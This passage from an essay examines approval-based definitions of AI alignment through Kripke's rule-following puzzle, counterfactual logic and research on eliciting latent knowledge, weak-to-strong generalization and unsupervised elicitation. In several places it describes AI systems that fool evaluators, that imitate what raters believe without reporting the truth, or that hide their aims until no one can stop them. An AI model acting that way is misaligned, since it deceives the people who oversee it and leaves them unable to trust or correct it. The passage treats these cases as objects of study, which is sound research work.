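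Brogaard and Salerno reply that the argument assumes a single set of ideal conditions for judging every claim. An approval-based definition can use different conditions for different outputs, such as a proof checker for a proof and engineers for a sea wall. Line 1 then doesn't follow, because the best conditions for judging $p$ may not be the best for judging whether those conditions obtain. Wright doubts that this always helps, since a clear-headed person in a well-lit study is also well placed to judge whether those conditions obtain. Brogaard and Salerno conclude that, without a radical revision of logic, any analysis of truth as what people would believe in good conditions commits some version of the fallacy.

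Wright's own repair moves the conditional to the front:

$$C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} (p \text{ is true} \leftrightarrow E \text{ approves } p)$$

In words, if conditions were good (C), E would approve $p$ if and only if $p$ were true. The claim that no one will ever examine the question under ideal conditions no longer causes trouble, because it would be false under those conditions and E would reject it. But the formula implies nothing about $p$ when C doesn't hold. This suits Wright, who wants to leave room for truths that nobody can now recognise, such as what happened in the Borden house. The formula is much less useful as a definition of alignment, because C never holds for the outputs that nobody can judge.

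### An adviser outside the situation

A more common repair keeps the ideal evaluator out of the situation she judges. Suikkanen describes a version by the philosopher Michael Smith, who uses the example of a squash player with a bad temper. If the player goes to shake his opponent's hand after losing, he will hit her. A perfectly rational version of the player would stay calm, so in his own situation he would want to shake hands. But he would advise the actual player to leave the court.

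An adviser to the city would likewise see that nobody has inspected the harbour wall, and would approve the advice to inspect it. She could also approve the claim that no one will ever examine a certain question under ideal conditions, because she would be judging the actual world, which contains no ideal examiner.

She still has to find out what the actual world is like. For the harbour wall, she needs only facts that people could collect, but no such facts would show whether the sailor sang, so she has to rely on C for that. The adviser model keeps her from disturbing the event but gives her no independent way to learn about it.

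The repair is also awkward when the evaluator is a group whose agreement is supposed to matter. Southwood proposed that an act is wrong if perfectly deliberating people would forbid it in a code they agreed to live by. Suikkanen objects that such people would never settle disagreements by force, so they would have no use for a rule against it, although real people need one. Southwood at first rejected the adviser version as incoherent, because perfect deliberators can agree on how they themselves will live but not on how anyone else will, but he later defended a theory modelled on Smith's. A city that defined a good plan by what its residents would agree to after ideal deliberation would face the same problem, since residents who never panicked in a flood might agree to do without sirens.

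### When she neither would nor would not approve

All these repairs assume that there is something E would say. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who developed the leading theory of "would" statements, disagreed about whether there always is. Roughly, both held that "if C held, E would approve" is true when E approves in the possible situations that satisfy C and otherwise differ least from the actual one. Stalnaker assumed that exactly one situation is closest. E either approves in that situation or doesn't, which gives the principle of conditional excluded middle, where $A$ is "E approves":

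$$(C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} A) \lor (C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg A)$$

Lewis allowed that two possibilities can be equally close to the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives his example, which he borrowed from W. V. Quine. The composer Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, they could both have been Italian or both French, and neither possibility seems closer to the facts. Lewis therefore denied both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been.

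Stalnaker answered that "closest" is vague. Each way of making it precise makes one of the two statements true, but nothing determines which way is correct. Shaffer (2016), in *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, argues that a simpler explanation, based only on what people can know, removes the need to appeal to vagueness.

Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support. "It's not the case that if you ate that mushroom, you would live" sounds like a warning that you would die. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, report that such evidence has recently made conditional excluded middle more popular. Judgments about probability also support Stalnaker. Most people say there is a 50% chance that a fair coin nobody ever flips would have landed heads, and they would say the same about tails. Those chances add up to 100%, which leaves none for the possibility that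 neither statement is true. Williamson (1988), however, defends Lewis in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*. Because "it is not true that she would approve" doesn't mean "she would not approve", "she would approve" and "she would not approve" can both be false, and every statement is still either true or false.

Suppose that, after long deliberation, E approves the coastal plan in some of the closest situations and rejects it in others. On Lewis's view, it is false that she would approve it, so on a strict reading of "if and only if" the plan is unacceptable. If her verdict on every rival plan varies in the same way, they are all unacceptable too, although the city has to do something. On Stalnaker's view, the plan is either acceptable or unacceptable, but it is indeterminate which. Neither view helps the council decide.

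### When the order of arguments decides

E's verdict may depend on the order in which she hears the arguments, even if she makes no factual mistakes. If she meets the families who would lose their homes before she sees the budget, she may come to care so much about displacement that the cost no longer affects her verdict. If she sees the budget first, she may have already settled on a spending limit that rules out helping the families by the time she meets them.

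Groups can depend on order even when nobody changes her mind. Suppose three councillors choose between building a wall, raising the houses and retreating inland. They all know the relevant facts and rank the options as follows:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wall | Retreat | Raise |
| Ben | Retreat | Raise | Wall |
| Cleo | Raise | Wall | Retreat |

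They vote on two options at a time, and the winner faces the remaining one. If the first vote is between the wall and retreat, the wall wins by two votes to one and then loses to raising the houses. If it is between retreat and raising, retreat wins and then loses to the wall. If it is between raising and the wall, raising wins and then loses to retreat. Each option wins under one of the three voting orders.

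More deliberation might break the cycle by changing someone's ranking, but it might not. C could fix the agenda, but then someone has to justify that choice. *Whose expected value?* raises the same problem for ideal agents in general, because anyone who appeals to one has to specify the reflection process that produces it. Having another idealised evaluator choose the process repeats the problem, because C must also specify how she deliberates.

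None of this affects the long proof. A careful enough check finds the same bad steps however E divides up the 17 million lines and whichever she reads first, so idealisation closes that gap. For the sailor's song, idealisation only moves the gap from what E can judge to what C tells her. For the coastal plan, it can create a gap. If the real councillors voted for the wall, a definition that refers to actual verdicts makes the wall acceptable, but one that refers to how they would vote after ideal deliberation may give no verdict until someone sets the agenda, and whoever sets it can choose the winner.

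## Whether past verdicts fix how approval extends to new cases

A defender of an approval-based definition could start from verdicts people have already given and extend them to outputs that nobody can judge, instead of imagining a better evaluator. For example, mathematicians have approved and rejected many short proofs. If those verdicts follow a rule, the rule should also apply to a proof of 17 million lines, even if nobody can read it. But any set of past verdicts fits more than one rule, and those rules differ on new cases.

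### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke set out the problem in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

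Her past sums don't help her, since quus gives the same result for all of them. Saying that she learned a method, such as adding the units and carrying the ten, doesn't help either. She has carried only finitely many times too, so the sceptic can ask why "carry" doesn't mean something that changes at 57.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets her use every fact about her past behaviour and her mind. He doesn't question her memory or her arithmetic either. If she still can't find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, he concludes that there isn't one. The same argument applies to what she means today and to any other word, so it would follow that nobody ever means anything. Kripke called that conclusion "insane and intolerable", and philosophers still disagree about how to avoid it.

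### Two rules for approving proofs

The same puzzle arises for approval. Compare two rules:

- **Rule A:** Approve a proof if and only if it is correct.
- **Rule B:** If a proof is short enough to read, approve it if and only if it is correct. If it is too long to read, approve it if and only if it is persuasive.

Suppose mathematicians have only ever judged proofs they could read, and have judged them all correctly. Their verdicts all fit both rule A and rule B. Now an AI system gives them a proof they can't read, with a convincing summary and a mistake in line nine million. They should reject it under rule A but approve it under rule B.

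Proof checkers let people judge more outputs, but not all. If a checker rejects a long, persuasive proof and mathematicians accept the rejection, their verdict fits A but not B. It also fits a revised B that draws the line at what people or their machines can check. Some outputs will still lie beyond that line, such as a long informal proof that nobody has translated into Lean.

An observer might ask which rule the evidence supports. This is an epistemic question, about what someone has reason to believe, and it resembles Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Until that time, every emerald anyone has seen fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, so he asked why people expect the next one to be green. The next emerald has a definite colour, and anyone who waits can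 see it.

Kripke asks what would make it true that people meant one rule rather than the other. Someone who had all the evidence could still ask this, and perhaps nothing would make it true.

More verdicts on checkable proofs answer neither question. Let $D$ be the record of past verdicts. Both rules predict it perfectly, so by Bayes' theorem

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

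Ten million more verdicts would rule out other hypotheses, such as that mathematicians approve only proofs by famous authors, but they wouldn't change the odds between A and B. They also wouldn't help answer the constitutive question, because they would fit both rules too.

### Dispositions

Kripke argues that the woman's dispositions don't establish that she meant plus. She isn't disposed to answer with the sum for all numbers, because most numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers.

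Simon Blackburn points out that dispositions can cover situations that never arise. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would still be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion.

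Blackburn's reply works better for proofs. With enough time or helpers, a referee could check 17 million lines by repeating the same kind of step, without needing a larger brain. But the reply depends on the referee already following a rule about correct steps, which is the point in dispute. If someone gave her the unreadable proof today, she would probably read the summary, look at who wrote it and form an impression, so her current dispositions fit B at least as well as A.

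People are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, 28 is correct and he never makes a mistake. Jared Warren tries to avoid this by counting only answers that people give in normal situations, when they aren't drunk, exhausted or badly hungover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person could still mean some quus-like function and give the sum by mistake. To exclude this case, Warren would have to require that the person means plus, which is what he set out to explain. His proposal also does little to separate A from B, because a sober, rested referee still can't read 17 million lines.

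Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) raise the same difficulty for language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. Training gives a model something like a disposition, since the model assigns probabilities to words even in contexts that were not in its training data. But that disposition could be for plus or for quus, and experiments can partly settle which.

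### Simplicity and natural properties

Rule A is shorter than rule B, so an observer who thinks simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true will start with higher odds on A. The formula above doesn't set those starting odds. This is a reasonable answer to the epistemic question but not to the constitutive one, because simplicity can help someone guess what the mathematicians meant only if there is something they meant. Kripke and Crispin Wright add that people don't find out what they themselves mean by comparing hypotheses. The woman who answers 125, for example, hasn't reviewed her old homework and decided that plus explains it best.

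Rule A may not even be simpler than rule B. If careful readers find a short proof persuasive exactly when it is correct, then rule B amounts to "approve a proof if it persuades you", which is as short as rule A.

David Lewis offered an answer to the constitutive question in 1983. He thought some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike, and that when people's use of a word fits several properties, the word refers to the most natural one. Adding large numbers is more like adding small ones than quadding large numbers is, so "plus" refers to addition. On this view, the fact that settles what a word refers to doesn't have to be a fact about anyone's mind.

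Lewis's view favours A because a proof's persuasiveness depends on human psychology, but whether each step follows from earlier ones doesn't. Boghossian, however, sees no notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and the properties that figure in laws of nature. Other critics object that Lewis gives speakers too little control over what their words mean, and that his view makes it hard to explain how they usually know what they mean without studying the structure of the world. The view also helps less with the thirty-year coastal plan than with proofs, because no obvious natural property corresponds to "good plan".

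### Shared practice

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about the individual that determines what she means. In his solution, people say that a woman means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her mistakes aren't bizarre. This way of talking is useful because customers who want five apples need a grocer who counts as they do. Boghossian and others object that the solution assumes what Kripke has denied. If there are no facts about which rule anyone follows, there is also no fact about whether people follow the rule for saying "she means addition".

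Mathematical practice supports rule A up to a point. When someone finds an error in a long proof that everyone had accepted, mathematicians withdraw their approval and say they were wrong to give it. Under rule B, they were right to approve the proof as long as it persuaded them. But the practice also fits another variant of B, under which they should approve a persuasive, unreadable proof unless someone will eventually find an error in it. This variant differs from A only on errors that nobody ever finds, and nobody will ever correct a verdict on those.

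*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the community view to machines. It argues that a machine can produce answers that match addition without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate and correct one's performance. Barman and colleagues draw a related contrast between a speaker, whom other people keep correcting, and a model tested on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases and judgements about them. An approval-based definition that extrapolates from a fixed set of verdicts has the same weakness as a benchmark. If shared practice determines which extension is correct, the definition has to refer to the continuing practice, including corrections that nobody has made yet.

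### Primitive facts about meaning

Some philosophers conclude that facts about meaning can't be explained in other terms. On this view, the mathematicians meant A, and no more basic fact makes this true. Kripke thought this answer desperate because it doesn't explain what kind of mental state meaning A is, or how a finite state could settle infinitely many cases. Colin McGinn replies that Kripke simply assumed that meaning must reduce to something else.

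Wright proposes that a person's best judgement about what she intends settles what she intends. If so, we can ask the mathematicians, and nearly all of them would say they meant A. Asking is less helpful with paid raters who compared thousands of AI answers. They may never have intended anything about outputs they couldn't follow, and asking them now might create an intention they didn't have when they made the comparisons.

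### When the evaluator's disposition is the standard

Nobody thinks that people's answers make 68 + 57 equal 125, so dispositions to make mistakes are a problem for a dispositional account of "plus". Under an approval-based definition, however, acceptability does depend on E's dispositions. If a persuasive summary would lead her to approve an unreadable proof, the definition counts the proof as acceptable even if it contains a mistake. Rule B could then be the right reading, and a system that followed it wouldn't have misunderstood the definition.

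Kripke also objected that dispositional accounts describe how a person will answer rather than how she should. Someone who takes E's approval as the standard cannot make this objection, because there is then no further standard by which E's approval could be wrong.

Defenders of the definition might reply that they always meant approval of correct proofs, but that is rule A, which doesn't mention an evaluator and amounts to the ground-truth definition. If they instead limit the definition to approval that E gives after checking, it implies nothing about a proof she can't check.

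E might also withhold judgment on the unreadable proof instead of being persuaded by it, though B would describe her more accurately if the rating form had no "can't tell" option.

For questions of value, there may be no rule A to rely on. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People may still want an AI system to extend their concepts as they would, even if their way of doing so depends on accidents of human psychology and they can't describe it. Similarly, what counts as a good coastal plan may depend on how residents would go on applying the word "good", so an account based on their dispositions is much more plausible here than it is for proofs.

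An approval-based definition still has to distinguish residents who think the question through from those whom someone has talked into an answer. Carlsmith is especially worried about this because an advanced AI system might be able to predict how people's answers would depend on its framing of a question. If any disposition to approve is enough, the system could make either plan acceptable by choosing the framing.

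### Can anyone establish that an AI system is aligned?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, uses the same puzzles to argue that nobody can reliably establish that an AI system is aligned. In his Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity on a set date, and then to lie. Both would behave identically until that date, so no earlier test could tell them apart. Arvan thinks studying a model's inner workings doesn't help, because that evidence also comes from a tiny share of the situations the model could face.

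The obvious reply is that this argument would undermine trust in almost everything. Twenty years of a friend's honesty are consistent with her being honest only until next March, and every falling apple is consistent with gravity stopping then. Arvan recommends aligning AI systems as societies align people, with incentives, policing and social pressure. But the evidence that policing works is also finite, and is consistent with policing working only until that date. In *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd answers the same argument by granting that permanent alignment is impossible, but only in the sense that anything permanent probably is.

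Arvan also claims that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely many misaligned rules fit any body of evidence. Counting rules doesn't establish this, since infinitely many hypotheses can share a small probability. Suppose someone gives "honest for good" a probability of 1/2, "starts lying on day 1" a probability of 1/4, "starts lying on day 2" a probability of 1/8, and so on. After $N$ honest days,

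$$P(\text{honest for good}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/2^{N+1}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-N}},$$

which is about 99.9% after ten days, although infinitely many rivals remain.

The reply defeats the claim that no finite evidence can establish alignment, but it doesn't show that anyone has enough evidence. Honest days count against "starts lying on day 12" once day 12 has passed, but they don't count against "lies once it has power" if the system never has power. The second hypothesis is also more plausible than emeralds turning blue, because an agent with aims its overseers would oppose may do better by hiding them until nobody can stop it. Rule B is plausible for a similar reason, since it departs from A exactly where evaluators can no longer check a proof.

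Ordinary induction also addresses only the epistemic question. It might let someone predict quite well which unreadable proofs mathematicians will approve, but even a perfect prediction would leave open whether approving those proofs fits what the mathematicians meant by their earlier verdicts.

### Deciding how to go on

In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) start from Wittgenstein's view that a rule doesn't determine its own application. People nevertheless tend to apply rules alike because they have had similar training and share a culture, a social group or a way of thinking. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya suggest giving AI systems something comparable. Instead of listing exceptions to an instruction, developers would show a system how different people carry it out in different settings, along with information about those people. Or trainers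 would say whether an action was satisfactory without explaining why, since an explanation would be another rule to interpret.

They acknowledge that this can't settle how a rule applies in a situation nobody foresaw. In one of their examples, chess players have a minute for each move, and a player accidentally knocks over some pieces during his turn. If the rules don't cover whether the time he spends putting them back counts, an official has to decide, and the decision can serve as a standard for later games. George Wilson similarly argues that what people mean by an expression is settled only over time.

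Mathematicians could decide between A and B in the same way, by declaring that long proofs must meet the same standard as short ones. But the chess official can apply his ruling because he can see how long the player took. Mathematicians who adopted rule A would know which standard an unreadable proof must meet, but they still couldn't tell whether the proof met it.

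## What models learn from the cases people can check

Developers can train an AI system on mathematicians' verdicts without first settling which rule the mathematicians meant. Training will give the system some way of judging unreadable proofs, and experiments can partly show what it is. The system might judge such a proof by whether it is correct (rule A) or by whether it would persuade those mathematicians (rule B).

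### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to describe the problem. People can watch the vault through a camera, but its machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage should look good to them.

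Some sequences produce good footage because the diamond is safe, and others because a thief has left a fake diamond or put a screen in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly in the theft cases, the predictor has to account for the trick, so its calculations must contain information about the theft. Christiano and his co-authors call this latent knowledge, and they want to train the system to report it.

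The obvious method is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly about scenes they can't follow. But at least two reporters would get every training question right: a direct translator, which uses the predictor's calculations to work out where the diamond is, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe.

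The two differ when the trick is too clever for people to notice. Asked whether a stolen diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people label every training scene correctly, both give the same answers on those scenes, so the feedback can't favour either. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage. For example, if they mislabel 20 of 1,000 scenes in a predictable way, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 980.

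Under an approval-based definition, C determines which reporter gives the acceptable answer. If E judges from the footage alone, she would approve "yes, the diamond is there", so the human simulator's answer is acceptable even though the diamond is gone. If C also gives her everything the predictor has worked out, she would approve the direct translator's answer instead.

Eliciting latent knowledge helps only if the system knows something that the evaluators don't. A system may have found the mistake in line nine million of a proof, or have better storm forecasts than a city's engineers. But it can't know whether the sailor sang in 1740. Even a perfect direct translator could report only how likely it is that he sang, given the system's evidence, which is almost no help in settling the question.

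### Two repairs and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each training method with a game. A "builder" proposes the method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. One such situation, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method, because they want one that works however capable AI systems become.

One idea is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the person watching. A human operator runs the vault and tries to fool a human viewer. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, numbered 1 to 100. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. The viewer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't and labels the scene unsafe, so a reporter that predicts the viewer's belief gets this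 scene wrong in training.

The breaker replies with a more thorough human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude after looking for all hundred flaws. It matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it still relies only on what people understand about cameras. If the AI system later fakes the camera's image by exploiting a fact about transistors that nobody knows, the simulator's answer is that the diamond is safe. The builder could have AI assistants teach the operator more physics. But training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow, so the system's predictions could still rely on facts the operator hasn't learned, and the breaker could propose a simulator of the better-educated operator.

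The builder can also try to favour the direct translator without changing the labels, by penalising complicated reporters. A direct translator might be simpler than a human simulator because it only has to identify how the predictor represents a few things, such as diamonds and rooms, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world.

Penalising complexity fails if the predictor is very large. The human simulator's complexity depends on human reasoning, which stays the same as the predictor grows, but the direct translator may become more complicated. If the predictor represents the room as a set of solid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents only atoms, or the fields that physicists use to describe them, the translator needs a long definition of which arrangements count as a diamond in the room. At some size the human simulator becomes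 simpler than the translator, and the penalty favours it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the physics example isn't very realistic, but note that the workings of existing neural networks already look hard to translate.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists among its honourable mentions a later proposal about two worlds with identical footage. The diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers about both, so trainers could reward reporters that tell them apart. However, a reporter might earn this reward by responding to a difference between the worlds that has nothing to do with the diamond.

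Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of the argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if the system considers it at least as probable as any other. If $o$ is what the system observes and $\Pr_A$ gives its own probabilities, then the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if and only if

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat y.$$

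They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs as well as possible will predict the evaluator's verdicts instead of answering honestly. If she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that predicts her verdicts.

The second theorem covers only training methods that don't favor any system over others that do equally well on the training cases. Real methods do favor some systems, because they find some solutions more easily than others. The theorem therefore shows that perfect feedback doesn't guarantee honesty, but developers can't use it to estimate how often training will produce a dishonest system.

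This definition of honesty also requires the system to give its best guess, even if it thinks that guess is only 51% likely to be right. This is awkward for questions that nobody can settle. If someone asked whether the sailor sang, a system that was honest by this definition might answer "no", and the person wouldn't learn that the system had almost no evidence.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

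People can't yet test directly whether their feedback would train a system that is far more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute at OpenAI, in which a weak language model plays the human evaluator. The experiment has three steps:

1. They train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new questions. This is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
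2. They train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it can do. Its score is the strong ceiling.

Later researchers kept this design, including those behind *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

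$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{75 - 60}{80 - 60} = \frac{15}{20} = 75\%.$$

A student that copied every label, mistakes included, would score 60% and have a PGR of zero. PGR doesn't measure how reliable the student is. A student that scored 75% would have recovered 50% of the gap if the ceiling were 90%, and more of it if the ceiling were lower, even though its accuracy would be the same.

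Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, the students nearly always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student, but almost none of it with the weakest supervisors. When the task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

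According to the researchers, a large student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned most of what it needs from the text it was trained on beforehand, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task it should do. Similarly, a child who marks an essay badly can still show a professional editor that the job is to correct spelling.

They got better results by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked well on all three tasks.

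The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to reproduce the errors. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR on the language questions by 15 percentage points, but identifying that point requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

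That last result may not hold when the supervisors are people. As Burns and colleagues point out, language models learn from so much human writing that a very capable one will probably be good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. Their student models had no comparable experience of the small language models that supervised them. The students' training data probably also included human discussions of many of the test questions, whereas a system more capable than any person might have knowledge that no one has written down.

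The ChatGPT task is the closest to learning approval, and it gave the worst results. Its "correct answers" were human raters' preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would still have learned what the raters preferred, including any wrong answers that fooled them.

Later research found other limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, in an image test, PGR fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the main limits are the supervisor's quality and the risk of training the student too long on the supervisor's labels.

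These results also raise a problem for defining acceptability by extrapolating from E's past verdicts, because what a capable model learns from those verdicts depends on how it is trained. On the language questions, adding one term to the training objective raised the recovered share of the gap from about 25% to nearly 80%, with the same supervisor and student. A definition that takes the right extrapolation to be whatever a capable model learns would therefore have to specify the training method as well as the verdicts, and its proponents would have to justify their choice of method. If they did so by showing that the method gives more accurate answers, they would be using ground truth as the standard.

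### From easy problems to hard ones

A student can also learn from good labels on easy problems instead of poor labels on hard ones. This setup is closer to the position of mathematicians, who can judge short proofs well but can't read a very long one. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) is an early study of this approach.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun et al., 2024) used mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The researchers trained a reward model on human feedback for levels 1 to 3, including feedback on individual steps, and then used it to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. When a language model with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem and the reward model helped choose among them, accuracy was 52.5% on a standard set of 500 problems.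 A smaller model, trained with the reward model's scores, reached 34.0%. These accuracies are low by current standards, but the reward model gave useful scores on harder problems than those it was trained on.

A judge trained on easy problems could plausibly assess hard ones in mathematics, because a step in a hard solution often follows from earlier ones in the same way as a step in an easy solution. This is less plausible for a thirty-year coastal plan. Engineers can find out whether a plan for next winter worked, but elections and migration, which could ruin a thirty-year plan, hardly matter over one winter. A judge trained on one-winter plans would have little chance to learn about them.

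### More approval without more accuracy

In the experiments so far, researchers hoped that a model would learn more than its evaluators could teach it, but a model can also learn to exploit its evaluators' limits. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a language model on human feedback made its wrong answers more convincing to people who had limited time to check them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that such training can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

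Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. A rater approves all the right answers and catches 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so she approves 60 answers. After training on her feedback, the model still gets 50 right but presents the wrong ones so convincingly that she catches only 20. She now approves 80. The model has become more aligned under an approval-based definition with her as the evaluator, although its answers are no more accurate and she believes 30 false ones instead of 10.

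Training has led the evaluator to approve more wrong answers, but her ratings alone look the same as they would if the model had improved. Experimenters can tell the difference because they know which answers are right. Nobody could do so for a proof that neither people nor machines can check.

### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels can teach a model to please or imitate people, one response is to stop using them, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed internal coherence maximisation, which searches for true-or-false labels for a set of statements such that the labels don't contradict each other and the model can predict each one from the others. According to Canavan and colleagues, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones when the training sets were small.

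Other methods use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple formula that computes a score from these numbers. A method from 2022 trains a probe without labels for which statements are true. It gives the model pairs such as "Is 7 prime? Yes" and "Is 7 prime? No", and searches for a formula that gives one a clearly high score and the other a clearly low score. Researchers hope that a formula that does this for many different questions is detecting truth.

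But a statement and its denial could also get opposite scores for properties besides truth, such as whether the party on the left would agree with it or whether a typical person would believe it. Canavan and colleagues therefore tested a range of methods on data where something other than truth stood out. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from an easy set of labelled statements, such as comparisons of two numbers. In one test, the models had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two candidates, after the researchers had added a line in which a character agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the prompts asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but the answers from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

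The researchers also tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands when almost all of the training examples were harmless. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random harmless sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. A probe trained on the easy set scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with a smaller one. When at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless, no other method scored above 75%.

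Perhaps the most relevant test mixed mathematics with political claims about what people ought to do, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and political claims middling scores. Some methods ranked the mathematics well, but all of them scored the political claims about as confidently as the mathematics, much as raters with no "can't tell" option have to give a verdict on every question.

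Canavan and colleagues found that combining several probes, or combining unlabelled data with easy labelled data, sometimes helped, but not reliably. They didn't test every method, and they admit that their mixture of school mathematics and politics is unrealistic. Still, their results are evidence against assuming that whatever a method finds in a model's activations is truth.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using the differences between evaluators rather than avoiding evaluators. During training, the system learns how judgements vary with the quality of the oversight. After training, developers ask it to answer as though an ideal evaluator were judging. This could usefully teach a system that better-informed evaluators are harder to fool. But no training example can come from an ideal evaluator, so the system has to extrapolate from the better and worse evaluators it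 has seen. It might infer that an ideal evaluator knows the truth, or that she is more careful than the best human experts but has the same blind spots.

### What hidden answers can establish

All of these experiments hide correct answers from the model or its supervisor and then use them to score the result. Burns and colleagues note that nobody would have such answers for tasks that people can't evaluate. They also used correct answers to choose their training methods, although they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks while developing those methods. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method may fail without anyone noticing when it is used on questions nobody can check.

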